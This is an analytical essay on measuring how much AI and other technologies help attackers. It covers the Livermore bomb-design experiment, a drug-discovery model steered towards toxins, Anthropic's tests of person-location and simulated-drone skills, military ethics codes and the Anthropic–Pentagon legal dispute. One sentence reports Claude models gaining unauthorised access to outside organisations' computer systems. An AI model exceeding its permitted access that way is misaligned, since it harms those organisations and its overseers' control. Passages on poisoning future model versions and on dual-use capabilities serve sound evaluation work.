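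They presented a final design for a hypothetical test in April 1967, about three years after the start. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at the laboratory, later told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". The National Security Archive, which has published the surviving documents, accepts that the experiment succeeded. The Nuclear Museum considers the question undetermined because officials have blacked out so much of the record, including the technical conclusions. Outsiders therefore have to rely on Frank's word and on official summaries.

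Livermore wanted to know how much protection secrecy gave, but it tested only people without the secrets, so the experiment lacked the comparison group needed to measure uplift. Still, if people without the secrets reliably succeed, access to the secrets can't add much to their chance of producing a design, though it might save them time. One success in one attempt is weak evidence of reliability, because a team with only a 5 per cent chance of success could also have succeeded on its first try.

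Frank also placed the three physicists in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and suggested that not just any three could have succeeded. They produced only a design, and their report assumed that the country already had a reactor, factories and several hundred staff. Making the nuclear material would have been the main expense. On the other hand, they chose the harder of two known types of weapon, partly because it was a more appealing problem. Two critics at the time remarked that a real government might prefer quick results.

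### A drug-discovery model turned towards poisons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is a small American company that uses AI to suggest molecules for new medicines. Spiez Laboratory, part of the Swiss defence department, invited it to speak at a 2021 conference on the security risks of new science about how others might misuse such software. The company's scientists admit that they had never thought about this before. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reports that they then had their software seek out molecules that it predicted would be toxic, which it normally avoids. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included known chemical weapons that were not in the training data, as well as new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic.

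This is a striking result about the software's capability. The scientists steered it towards compounds like the nerve agent VX, but it had not seen the known weapons in training and still generated them, which is some evidence that its predictions are meaningful. However, the scientists made none of the molecules and did not check whether anyone could. They also did not compare people who had the software with people who didn't, so the test provides neither of the two rates needed to measure uplift.

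Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, doubts that the danger is new, given that so many chemical agents already exist. That objection is strong if an attacker's main difficulty is making and spreading a poison, because a longer list of poisons helps with neither. Urbina and colleagues reply in effect that novelty can matter, since governments watch for known chemicals. They also point out that much of the software and data is freely available. This makes misuse easier, but it also means the company's own product adds less than the result suggests.

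### Finding people and steering simulated drones

Anthropic published tests of military and intelligence skills in September 2026, on the same day as Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes real cases. The tests covered several Claude models and some Chinese models that anyone can download, including Kimi K3. For the tests of finding people, the models linked social media accounts that belonged to one person and worked out places from photographs and posts. For the weapons tests, they wrote flight software for a simulated drone, tried it out and revised it over a dozen or so launches. These are the main results:

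| Task | Comparison | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Link accounts in simulated social media | About 2.5 hours for a person just to read a typical sample | Claude Mythos Preview scored highest and took about 11 minutes |
| Place 6,000 real photographs on a map | Median error of 151 km for the best players of GeoGuessr, a geography game | Mythos Preview 37 km, Opus 5 181 km, Kimi K3 385 km |
| Locate the homes of 1,697 people from a week of real posts | 727 km for always guessing New York | Mythos Preview 20 km, Kimi K3 26 km, Sonnet 5 31 km |
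| Fly a simulated drone into a vehicle | No human group | Opus 5 hit in 20% of launches, Mythos Preview 13%, Kimi K3 1.6% |
| Drop a simulated load within 5 m of a target | No human group | Opus 5 and Mythos 5 nearly always hit a fixed target; the best score on a weaving one in gusty wind was 28% |
| Reach a destination when satellite signals fail or mislead | No human group | Opus 5 came within 5 m on about a third of flights without a signal; no model managed the hardest setting |

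Anthropic states that "we do not measure uplift directly". The human comparisons are also rough. The GeoGuessr players saw different pictures, taken from streets, and could move around in them. The figure of 2.5 hours is an estimate of reading time, and no analyst did the task. There was no human comparison for the drone software, so we can't tell whether an amateur with a model would do better than one with a search engine.

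Anthropic regards the drone scores as a minimum, because the models had no internet access and no human partner to catch their mistakes. That is reasonable for the models' capability, but not necessarily for how much they help an attacker. Outside the laboratory, people can look up published methods with or without a model, so the success rates of both groups would rise. The difference between those rates could be larger or smaller than the scores suggest.

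Subtracting success rates may be the wrong way to measure how much a technology helps an attacker find people. Anthropic argues that most people are protected by the amount of work it takes to look for them. A secret service could probably always find one dissident if it assigned enough analysts. If a file that takes two and a half hours to read now takes 11 minutes to analyse, the same service can get through about 14 times as many files in a day. Its success rate for any one person might hardly change, but it could search for far more people. A trial for the rescue company's police row should therefore count how many protesters an officer can follow in a shift, as well as how often the officer succeeds with one.

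### Making the hazard in order to measure it

To measure the detector's uplift for the police, the rescue company's team would have to supply what the police still lack, which in the attack tree is first of all software that links marks from one picture to the next. If the team writes that software for a trial, the company will own the tool it hoped the police would never get. The team could instead have an assistant link the marks by hand, out of sight of the people playing the police. The assistant would be slower than a program and might make fewer mistakes, which would distort the measured uplift, but there would be no program for anyone to steal or buy.

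The Livermore physicists worked within a system designed to contain the hazard they created. They had security clearances, and any weapon design they produced was legally secret from the moment it existed. The drug-discovery company had no such system. Urbina and colleagues write that they can erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them, and that they had "crossed a grey moral boundary". They left details of the method out of the published paper.

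A test can also teach people dangerous skills. The biology trial gave 153 people weeks of practice at tasks the organisers chose because they resembled dangerous work. Hong and colleagues limited this risk by using harmless materials and splitting the work into separate exercises, and an independent ethics board approved the plan. Some tests cause damage directly. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems.

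Before running a trial that creates a hazard, a team should ask what decision the result could change. If the company would refuse to sell tracking software regardless of the result, the trial would add danger without affecting the decision. If the team goes ahead, it can limit the danger in several ways, but each makes the test less realistic.

Harmless tasks and willing participants make these tests less realistic. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, notes that researchers can't recruit terrorists. They have to guess which traits matter, such as education or experience with AI, and find other people who have them. Most participants in the biology trial were undergraduates, and they did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which may be where many real attackers would fail. People who fear arrest would hide better than the volunteers on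 the rescue company's hillside, so that trial may overstate how often the guards would find them.

Testing whether a model can identify people harms no one if the people are simulated. For its account-linking test, Anthropic had a model write the messages of two fictional protest movements, in Mexico City and Kolkata. The messages were repetitive and sometimes stilted. Real people's accounts might be easier to link, because real people have habits that the simulation lacks, or harder, because their lives are messier. Anthropic therefore uses the scores to compare models, not to estimate how often they would succeed against real protesters.

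For the home-finding test, Anthropic used real posts from 2010, with codes in place of the users' names. At least one model placed 135 of the 1,697 users within a kilometre of home. Most of these users had named a street, a student hall or some other clear landmark, but Anthropic attributes 17 successes to subtler signs such as slang and local sports teams. A monitor blocked any web search that contained a user's code or a quotation from a post. Anthropic suspects that these and other limits lowered the scores, so the result may understate what an unrestricted searcher could do.

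The limits did not fully protect the users either. One had written a memorial to a grandmother that included her surname, and two models searched family records for it. They found roughly the right area but missed the home by about 90 kilometres. The user almost certainly never agreed to take part in such a test. Using recent posts from people who had consented would make the test fairer and more up to date, but they may write more carefully if they know someone will try to find them.

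A stopping rule states in advance when the team will end a test. Urbina and colleagues stopped before making any molecules, which avoided creating a physical danger but left open whether the molecules could be made. Livermore planned a one-year experiment, then extended it until the physicists had a finished design. An experiment that runs until it succeeds shows that success is possible, but gives little evidence of how often other teams would succeed in the time available to them.

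Stopping a trial early can also make a false positive more likely. Suppose the rescue company's team checks its hillside trial five times, at equal intervals, and stops as soon as the 95 per cent interval excludes zero. A detector that makes no difference would then appear to make one about 14 per cent of the time, instead of 5 per cent. The team can correct for this by using a stricter test at each check, provided it fixes the number of checks before the trial starts.

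Some tests are better left undone. Anthropic did not test how much better the models would do without its restrictions on identifying people, and wrote that it wanted to be cautious about whether and how to investigate this. It also flew no real drones in these tests and left locating people on a thinly populated battlefield to future research. As a result, the tests provide the least evidence about the uses closest to real violence.

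### A developer testing its own product

A developer that measures the danger of its own model can benefit from a low score, which makes the model easier to release, or from a high one, which advertises its power, especially to customers in defence. In the September tests, which included a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, Claude models did best at every task. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic's misuse report accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's models. Anthropic also used the test results to argue that democracies should protect their lead in chips, a policy that would hold back its Chinese competitors. None of this shows that the scores are wrong, but Anthropic chose the tasks, and a different choice might have produced a different ranking.

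The usual argument for letting developers test their own models is that nobody else can do it as well. A developer can test a model before release and with its safeguards switched off, while outsiders often see only the protected product. It can also fix the problems it finds. If a company stopped testing for fear of seeming biased, it would know less about its own models, and so would everyone else. These reasons justify letting developers run tests, but not relying on their tests alone.

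Outsiders can take over the parts of a test where bias does the most harm. Anthropic did this when it tested whether models can fly a drone through an office to find and follow a person, which is very close to the rescue company's task. Andon Labs, an outside company, built the test in consultation with Anthropic, ran it on models from three developers and did not give Anthropic access to it. On four of the five parts, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the standard that Andon's engineers had set, but it flew the real drone into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway. The engineers had used AI themselves, so this too was a test of capability.

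*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers run uplift studies with government safety institutes where possible, and publish the scores of people alone, AI alone and both together, with uncertainty intervals. Those scores would have shown whether Anthropic's models helped anyone and whether a person was still needed.

Outside researchers can have interested funders too. One backer of the biology trial was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which also sat on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues let their funders discuss the design but gave them no authority over it. They registered the main outcome before participants began, and the analysis plan before anyone knew who had been in which group. METR reports that the result surprised most specialists, but by then any change to the main question would have been obvious.

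## Deciding what counts as misuse: law, military codes, company rules and public views

When a language model in the Vals AI tests marked a soldier in a drone image, the testers took it as a sign of a missing safeguard. An army that uses a model to find enemy soldiers would consider the same mark correct and a refusal a failure. Some developers of military AI count refusals as defects, and the Department of War's January 2026 strategy calls for models without usage policies "that may limit lawful military applications".

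The testers and the army disagree about which standard to apply, though they agree about what is in the image. A red team can take its standard from the law of armed conflict, the customer's military code, the seller's own rules, its members' consciences, or the views of the public and of people who would be harmed.

### The law of armed conflict and the review of new weapons

Of these standards, the law has the widest agreement. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that sets out the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution, has 174 member states. The same rules bind both sides in a war. When a red team reports a breach, it is citing rules that the customer's lawyers have to apply.

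Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A reviewer can approve a weapon for use in open desert but not in towns. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) tells staff who work on AI in a weapon system to seek legal advice as early as possible, so that lawyers can decide whether and when the system needs a review. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's rules require legal reviews of weapons.

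The rescue company's detector is not a weapon, but it probably becomes part of a means of warfare once the ministry uses it to direct artillery. The duty to review it then falls on the ministry's government, and governments seldom publish such reviews. The red team can still ask whether the ministry has reviewed the detector, for which use and in which version, because the detector may behave differently each time the engineers retrain it.

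Article 36 is of limited help with misuse. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol explains that a state must assess a weapon's normal, expected use but need not foresee every misuse, since people can misuse almost any weapon. A reviewer could therefore clear the detector without asking whether officers will one day aim at the wounded or whether the police will borrow it.

Many people also think that the law permits too much. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, give the example of an openly hostile child soldier. Shooting the child may be lawful, but they ask whether there is an alternative. Proportionality has no agreed numerical limit, and outsiders can hardly check it if nobody counts the dead. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, a commentary for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, criticises the British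 defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm. The law of armed conflict also does not apply to police at a peacetime demonstration.

Its defenders can answer that it was only meant as a minimum, and that human rights law and national law cover the police. This is a good answer as long as nobody treats the minimum as the full standard. The Department of War's strategy comes close to doing so, because it requires officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

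### Military codes and their status in 2026

Since 2020 several armed forces have adopted ethical principles for AI. These address questions that the law mostly leaves open, such as who is responsible for an AI system's output and how thoroughly the system must be tested. They are also useful to a red team because a customer such as a defence ministry can dismiss a supplier's moral views more easily than its own published commitments.

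| Body | Principles | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable, governable (2020) | The January 2026 strategy does not withdraw them by name, but orders changes to existing AI guidance |
| Britain | Human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, reliability (2022) | Current; detailed rules date from 2024, and a further framework is in preparation |
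| Australia | Accountable, bias and harm mitigation, explainable, human-centric, reliable and secure | Current policy since March 2026 |
| NATO | Lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, bias mitigation (2021) | Current; the alliance kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024 |

The American principles came first. *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) reports that an advisory board spent 15 months on them and held public consultations, expert round tables and a classified "red team" session. It is hard to judge how much influence they have now. The January strategy has a passage on responsible AI under the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", and directs the Pentagon's AI office to align all existing AI policy guidance with the memorandum. Defense One (2026) reported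 that the strategy treats responsible AI as one of the "blockers" to remove, although the memorandum's list of blockers does not mention it. Pentagon-funded researchers were still using the five principles as their standard in May 2026.

A separate American directive, number 3000.09, has governed autonomy in weapons since 2012. Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing in May 2026 that the department was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate", as The Cipher Brief reported.

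Britain turned its principles into detailed rules in the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024). The rules also affect suppliers, because the ministry wants assurance that commercial technology is consistent with "shared ethical principles and values". Each defence organisation has a senior officer who must make sure it can show how it addressed every principle. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) treats both the principles and the rules as current policy. In the ministry's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), its leaders urged staff in June 2026 to adopt AI faster and to "be bold". They also promised to develop a legal and ethical framework, but did not explain how it would relate to the existing principles. In October, Cole and Wilkinson's *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) still called for limits.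 That month a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026) described Britain's work with the United Nations and NATO on responsible military AI, but mentioned no new binding rules.

Australia's policy is the most specific about who is responsible. At every stage of an AI system's life, one "Accountable Officer" must record and accept its risks and limitations, and must pass them on in writing when someone else takes over. The policy's list of related documents does not include the earlier method by Devitt and colleagues, which has a checklist and risk matrix. A red team that relied on that method should check whether anyone in the department still uses it.

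An obvious weakness of these codes is that the armed forces write and interpret the rules for their own conduct, and can rewrite them. In Australia, parliamentary committees and auditors can investigate the department, but they do not approve individual systems. Even so, a public code gives the red team a commitment it can quote and an official it can question about it. If the team records which version it used, later changes will be visible. Stanley-Lockman warns that allied forces with different ethical rules may be unable to operate together, and that partners may think a country with stricter rules is avoiding its share of the danger.

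### Company rules

A red line is a use that a company refuses to allow, even if the customer wants it. Companies can reasonably claim the right to draw such lines, because they know best where their products are unreliable and because people who make something can decide what they will help others do with it. Company rules can also cover uses that no military code covers. For instance, the rescue company's clause on peaceful gatherings would still apply if the ministry lent the detector to the police, provided the contract makes the ministry responsible for how borrowers use it.

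In the dispute over the limits that Anthropic set, Pete Hegseth demanded access to its models for "every LAWFUL purpose", according to Common Dreams. There is a serious argument for this demand. Elected officials, unlike a private board, answer to voters for how an army fights. An army also can't base its plans on a tool if the supplier may object in the middle of an operation.

The company can reply that declining to sell something is not giving orders to the army, because the army is free to buy elsewhere. That reply is strong for a small maker of rescue software but weaker for one of the few firms that can build a leading model. Company rules can also change when the market does. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons and dropped the promise in February 2025. A red team should therefore allow for the possibility that the sales department will ask the board to change the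 company's rules, perhaps during the review.

### The conscience of a team member

People who drafted a rule years ago can't have foreseen every case, so a tester who sees the detector in use may recognise a wrong that no rule mentions. Military law already relies partly on individual judgement, since a soldier must refuse an order to commit an obvious crime. Arkin and colleagues treat the case of the child soldier as a matter of conscience, along with taking part in a war one considers unjust.

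Team members' consciences may differ about what counts as misuse, and a sponsor who picks the members can influence the result. The pacifist view that all warfare is wrong is coherent, but a team that adopted it would call every military use misuse, and the board would not learn which uses are worse. Members can reduce this problem by giving reasons that others can examine. A personal objection is enough to justify declining a task, but to persuade a colleague that a use is wrong, a member has to point to a harm or a broken promise.

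### The public and the people who would be harmed

The people on the mountain pass would bear risks that others accept on their behalf, so they have a strong claim to be heard. The law also makes some room for wider public opinion. When no treaty rule covers a case, Additional Protocol I still protects civilians and combatants under principles derived partly from "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers dispute how much that phrase requires, and the Protocol gives no method for finding out what the public conscience is.

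Alvarado Garcia and colleagues describe affected communities as often absent from AI red teaming or present only as tokens. Testers who do consult them tend to collect their views without giving them any power over the decision. Most collections of test requests come from institutions in richer countries and are in English, and the choice of language can hide a harm. In one experiment that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite, language models made harsher criminal judgements about speakers of African-American English than about speakers of Standard American English. Testers who wrote only in Standard American English would have missed this.

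Judgements of harm vary with who makes them, so asking more people does not produce a single answer. For *D3CODE* (2024), Aida Davani and colleagues had more than 4,000 people in 21 countries rate about 4,500 sentences for offensiveness. Ratings differed substantially between regions, and the raters' moral values, such as how much they cared about authority or purity, helped explain the differences.

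*The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, found a similar pattern with graver choices. In almost 40 million decisions, volunteers on a website chose whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Across the world they tended to save more lives over fewer and the young over the old, but the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. The volunteers were self-selected, so they do not represent their countries, and neither experiment shows how villagers and officers would judge a drone picture. Still, the two experiments make it unlikely that any one panel could represent everyone's views.

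The usual practice of taking a majority among raters can hide such a difference. Suppose 100 people rate a use of the detector (the numbers are invented). Seventy come from the capital, and 20 per cent of them call it harmful. The other 30 come from the valley, and 80 per cent of them do. In total, 14 + 24 = 38 people call it harmful, so the majority verdict is "harmless". If the team recruited 30 people from the capital and 70 from the valley, and opinion within each group stayed the same, the total would be 6 + 56 = 62 and the verdict "harmful". The team could report the two groups separately so that the board would see the disagreement whatever the mix.

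Public opinion can also be unjust. A majority may approve of the police following members of an unpopular minority home. The people a system would harm are not neutral either, since an enemy soldier will object to any system that finds soldiers. People at risk should be heard, but being at risk doesn't by itself make their judgment correct.

### Why principles do not settle cases

A code of ethics still has to be interpreted after it is adopted. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, compare ethical principles for AI to those in a constitution, which are so general that they conflict when applied to a case. The principles do not include a rule for balancing them, and American guidance leaves that to developers and officers who may have no training in ethics. For example, the guidance includes a question about whether staff have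 clearly defined their tasks, but gives no criteria for a good answer. Blanchard and colleagues also cite a survey experiment in which software developers and students who had read a code of ethics gave much the same answers as those who had not.

Two aims within a single principle can conflict. Britain and Australia, for example, both ask for "bias and harm mitigation". In the winter trial, the rescue company's detector found 95 of 100 adults but only 70 of 100 children. The engineers could reduce this bias by lowering the score that a spot needs before the software marks it. The software would then find more children but also mark more rocks and sheep. A mountain rescue volunteer can tolerate these extra false marks, but an officer choosing targets would have to check them in the same few minutes, so reducing the bias might increase the harm.

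Blanchard and colleagues argue that the choice of metric also changes the verdict. Suppose a second version of the detector finds 80 of 100 adults and 80 of 100 children. The old version does better on the total found, by 165 to 160. The new version does better on the gap between adults and children, and on the number of children found. Both versions are "reliable" and "mitigate bias" in some sense, and the code does not specify which measure to use. Blanchard and colleagues add that a team relying on numbers alone will probably achieve only superficial compliance.

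In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) use synthetic data to ask in which of two scenarios it is better to use a hypothetical autonomous weapon. The weapon scores each situation on force protection, where a high score favours an attack that protects its own side's troops, and on proportionality, where a high score means that an attack is more likely to be permissible. A scenario dominated by danger to the troops averages 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, while an ethically more complex scenario averages 8 and 10.

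If *w* is the weight of force protection and 1 − *w* the weight of proportionality, the danger scenario scores 15*w* + 4(1 − *w*) and the complex one scores 8*w* + 10(1 − *w*). The two scores are equal when *w* is 6/13, or about 0.46. Akay and colleagues calculate the weight with three different formulas, which give 0.54, 0.50 and 0.07. With the first two weights, the weapon is better suited to the danger scenario, and with the third it is better suited to the complex one.

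These formulas start from how much each attribute varies in simulation, not from anyone's judgement of how important proportionality is. The one that gives 0.07 also adds weight where the results depart from an expert's expectations. Akay and colleagues note that if casualties are high in every scenario, they should count for less. This makes sense for choosing between scenarios, because a factor that is the same in all of them can't separate them. As a moral weight it would be alarming, since civilian deaths would count least when every option killed many civilians. The paper assumes that a commander has already approved the measures and their ranges, and that a human makes the final choice from the simulated options. But it also suggests that an autonomous weapon could calculate the weights itself before deciding whether to fire.

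### ASIMOV: putting numbers on ethical difficulty

DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) asked researchers to score how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to perform it. The scoring is modelled on the readiness levels that engineers use to describe how mature a technology is. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December, including one to Lockheed Martin and one to the University of New South Wales, and stressed that the programme does not build weapons. The agency had asked for $5 million for the programme in 2024 and $22 million for 2025, according to The New Republic.

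The argument for trying to measure ethical readiness is that the codes are too general to compare one weapon with another. In ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025), a researcher on one of the teams complained that international debate had stayed "at a level of generality". A score could show that a drone is fit for use in the desert but not in a town. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

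The standard behind the scores is largely military. DARPA defines "military operational values" as the principles, standards or qualities that people consider important in guiding military personnel on operations, and it makes adherence to the commander's intent a key part of the programme. A separate group of advisers supplies views from outside those values. DARPA formally tests a scoring method on how many cases it can score, how much its results shift when a scenario changes slightly, and how few measures it needs. A method could pass all of these tests and still measure the wrong thing, so the advisers' influence matters a great deal.

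*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) applies such a score to a simulated drone. The DARPA-funded team includes people from Kitware, which holds one of the ASIMOV contracts. They broke the five American principles down into 135 things that a simulator can record, then sent the drone to find targets, such as a mobile radar, in 215 settings. The drone recognised objects well and usually completed its mission, but even in the easier settings it was poor at holding back from marking targets near civilians, which a test of mission success alone would not have shown. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

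The difficulty scale is less convincing. In the worked example, difficulty rises with rain, fog, altitude and the time from noon, all of which make vehicles harder to see. The scale would therefore rate a child soldier in bright sunshine as an easy case. The tests with bystanders come closer to ethics because they vary the number and nearness of civilians, and users can add other factors. But someone still has to decide how much a factor such as the presence of a child should add to the difficulty score.

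REBAR's scoring can also raise a drone's score when it fails a check. Suppose a drone faces three checks with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. If it passes them all, it scores 30, because the method certifies a drone only up to the lowest difficulty among the checks it passes. If it fails the easiest check, the method leaves that check out and the score rises to 50. A drone with one perfect run and one run with that failure therefore averages 40, while a drone with two perfect runs averages 30. The failure lowers only a separate confidence figure, from 100 to 83 per cent. Diller and colleagues separate the two figures on purpose, but a buyer who looked only at the score would choose the worse drone.

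Arkin and colleagues, who also had DARPA funding, assess legality separately from wider ethics. A weapon gets 0 if the proposed use is illegal, 1 if the use only just meets the law as a military lawyer reads it, and more if it does better. A letter records anything beyond the law, such as A for deliberately reducing civilian harm further than the law requires. No letter can make up for a 0, which is a sound idea. However, the letters record only merits, so a lawful use that many people consider wrong would get a number with no letter.

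### The detector judged by every standard

The rescue company's team now judges three uses of the detector. In this example, the ministry has adopted a code like Australia's, and the company's rules forbid any help with choosing targets and any use against peaceful gatherings. The team has also commissioned a survey in the ministry's country and, for each use, interviewed 12 people it might harm. All the figures are invented.

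| Standard | Finding the wounded | Marking combatants | Tracking protesters home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Allowed | Allowed, if officers verify each target and spare the wounded | Does not apply |
| Ministry's code | Allowed | Allowed, once a named officer accepts the test results | Does not apply to the police |
| Company's rules | Allowed | Misuse | Misuse |
| Consciences of the five members | All five allow it | Three allow it | All five call it misuse |
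| Public in the ministry's country | 94% allow it | 68% allow it | 54% allow it |
| People who might come to harm | Ten of 12 allow it; two fear that the army will see the marks | Nine of 12 call it misuse | 11 of 12 call it misuse |

If the team treats the law as a minimum, it rejects whatever is unlawful and leaves everything else open. Stanley-Lockman found this view among several American allies. If the team applied only the law of armed conflict, it would reject none of the three uses, not even following protesters home. That failure comes from the choice of law, because human rights law protects privacy and peaceful assembly, and following every marcher home without suspicion of a crime would very probably breach it. Once the team adds human rights law, it rejects tracking protesters. Marking combatants remains lawful under certain conditions, and the team still doesn't know whether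 the company should help with it.

Giving every standard a veto rules out both marking combatants and tracking protesters, because the company's rules forbid them. This protects people whom a majority would overlook, and it suits irreversible harms. But the team has to decide who holds the veto. If each interviewee has one, the two who distrust the army can stop the search for the wounded, some of whom may then die. If each team member has one, a single pacifist can block anything the army wants. A veto is workable only for a short list of harms that the team agrees on before it sees the results.

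If each row gets one vote and the majority decides, marking combatants is allowed by four votes to two. Tracking protesters is misuse by three votes to one if the team leaves out the standards that do not apply, but the vote is tied at three each if the team counts those standards as allowing it. The result also depends on which standards get a row. Adding the British and NATO codes would change the vote on marking combatants to six to two in favour, although those codes largely repeat the one already included.

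Voting can fail even when everyone applies the same standard, because misuse requires both harm and a rule against that harm. Suppose that three members vote on whether the company's rules make some new use misuse:

| Member | Will it cause harm? | Do the rules forbid that harm? | Is it misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lawyer | Yes | No | No |
| Rescuer | No | Yes | No |

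Suppose a three-member team counts a use as misuse only if it is harmful and against the rules. Two members expect harm and two think the rules forbid the use, but only one thinks both. The team therefore finds misuse if it votes on each question separately, but rejects it by two to one if it votes only on the conclusion, although no member has reasoned badly. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox. The team has to decide in advance which vote counts, and should record the reasons as well as the result.

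The remaining option is to report the verdict under each standard separately. This keeps information that would be lost in a vote and lets readers see which standard the board overrode, but the board can pick the verdict it likes best. The team can limit this by also applying a legal minimum, which rules out unlawful uses before the board chooses. That combination seems the best of these arrangements for a red team, because its job is to inform the decision rather than make it.

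The report to the rescue company's board would then reject the tracking of protesters as unlawful and approve the search for the wounded, on condition that only rescuers see the marks. For marking combatants, it would include the whole column, with the two members who object and the nine interviewees who call it misuse. The company's rules forbid that use, so the board can't approve it without changing them, and the minutes would show which directors voted for the change.

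## Who has the last word: the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The rescue company's board can keep its rule against choosing targets, but the ministry may then refuse to buy, or do something worse. This happened to Anthropic in 2026, when it kept two rules that the Pentagon wanted it to drop and the Pentagon declared it a risk to national security. Disputes over contract terms usually stay private, but much of the evidence in this one is public because it reached two courts.

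### From a contract clause to a national security risk

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Military users had a version called Claude Gov, whose terms were looser than the public version's and allowed foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. For a long time the Pentagon did not treat these restrictions as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

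That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft wording for three months. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

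Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an account that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department would either declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is essential. On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

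At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and told every company that does business with the military to end "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Michael's four-page risk analysis is dated 2 March, and Hegseth made the formal determination the next day. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here".

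### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, and only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, may review decisions under one of them. Anthropic therefore sued both there and in another court on 9 March. It stressed the difference between the two laws in its brief to the D.C. Circuit (Anthropic, 2026).

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
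| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously add functions or otherwise "subvert" it | The same acts, extracting data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | District court in California, Judge Rita Lin | D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Ruling in 2026 | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found serious procedural faults. The law requires the secretary to consider less drastic measures, but the record contained no discussion of any. The department's own rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. A red team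 with that conflict of interest would not count as independent. Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded the president's powers, and said the department was free to choose another supplier.

Much of the California case concerned what Anthropic could do to a model already in use. Michael warned in his memo that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that a deployed model does not change and that the company can't access it, switch it off or see what users ask it. The government did not rebut this evidence. The department also tests every new version before approving it. Government lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" future versions.

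The D.C. Circuit took this concern about new versions more seriously. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's answer that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The department will need new versions, and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves through training. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant, because the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions about regulating AI. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

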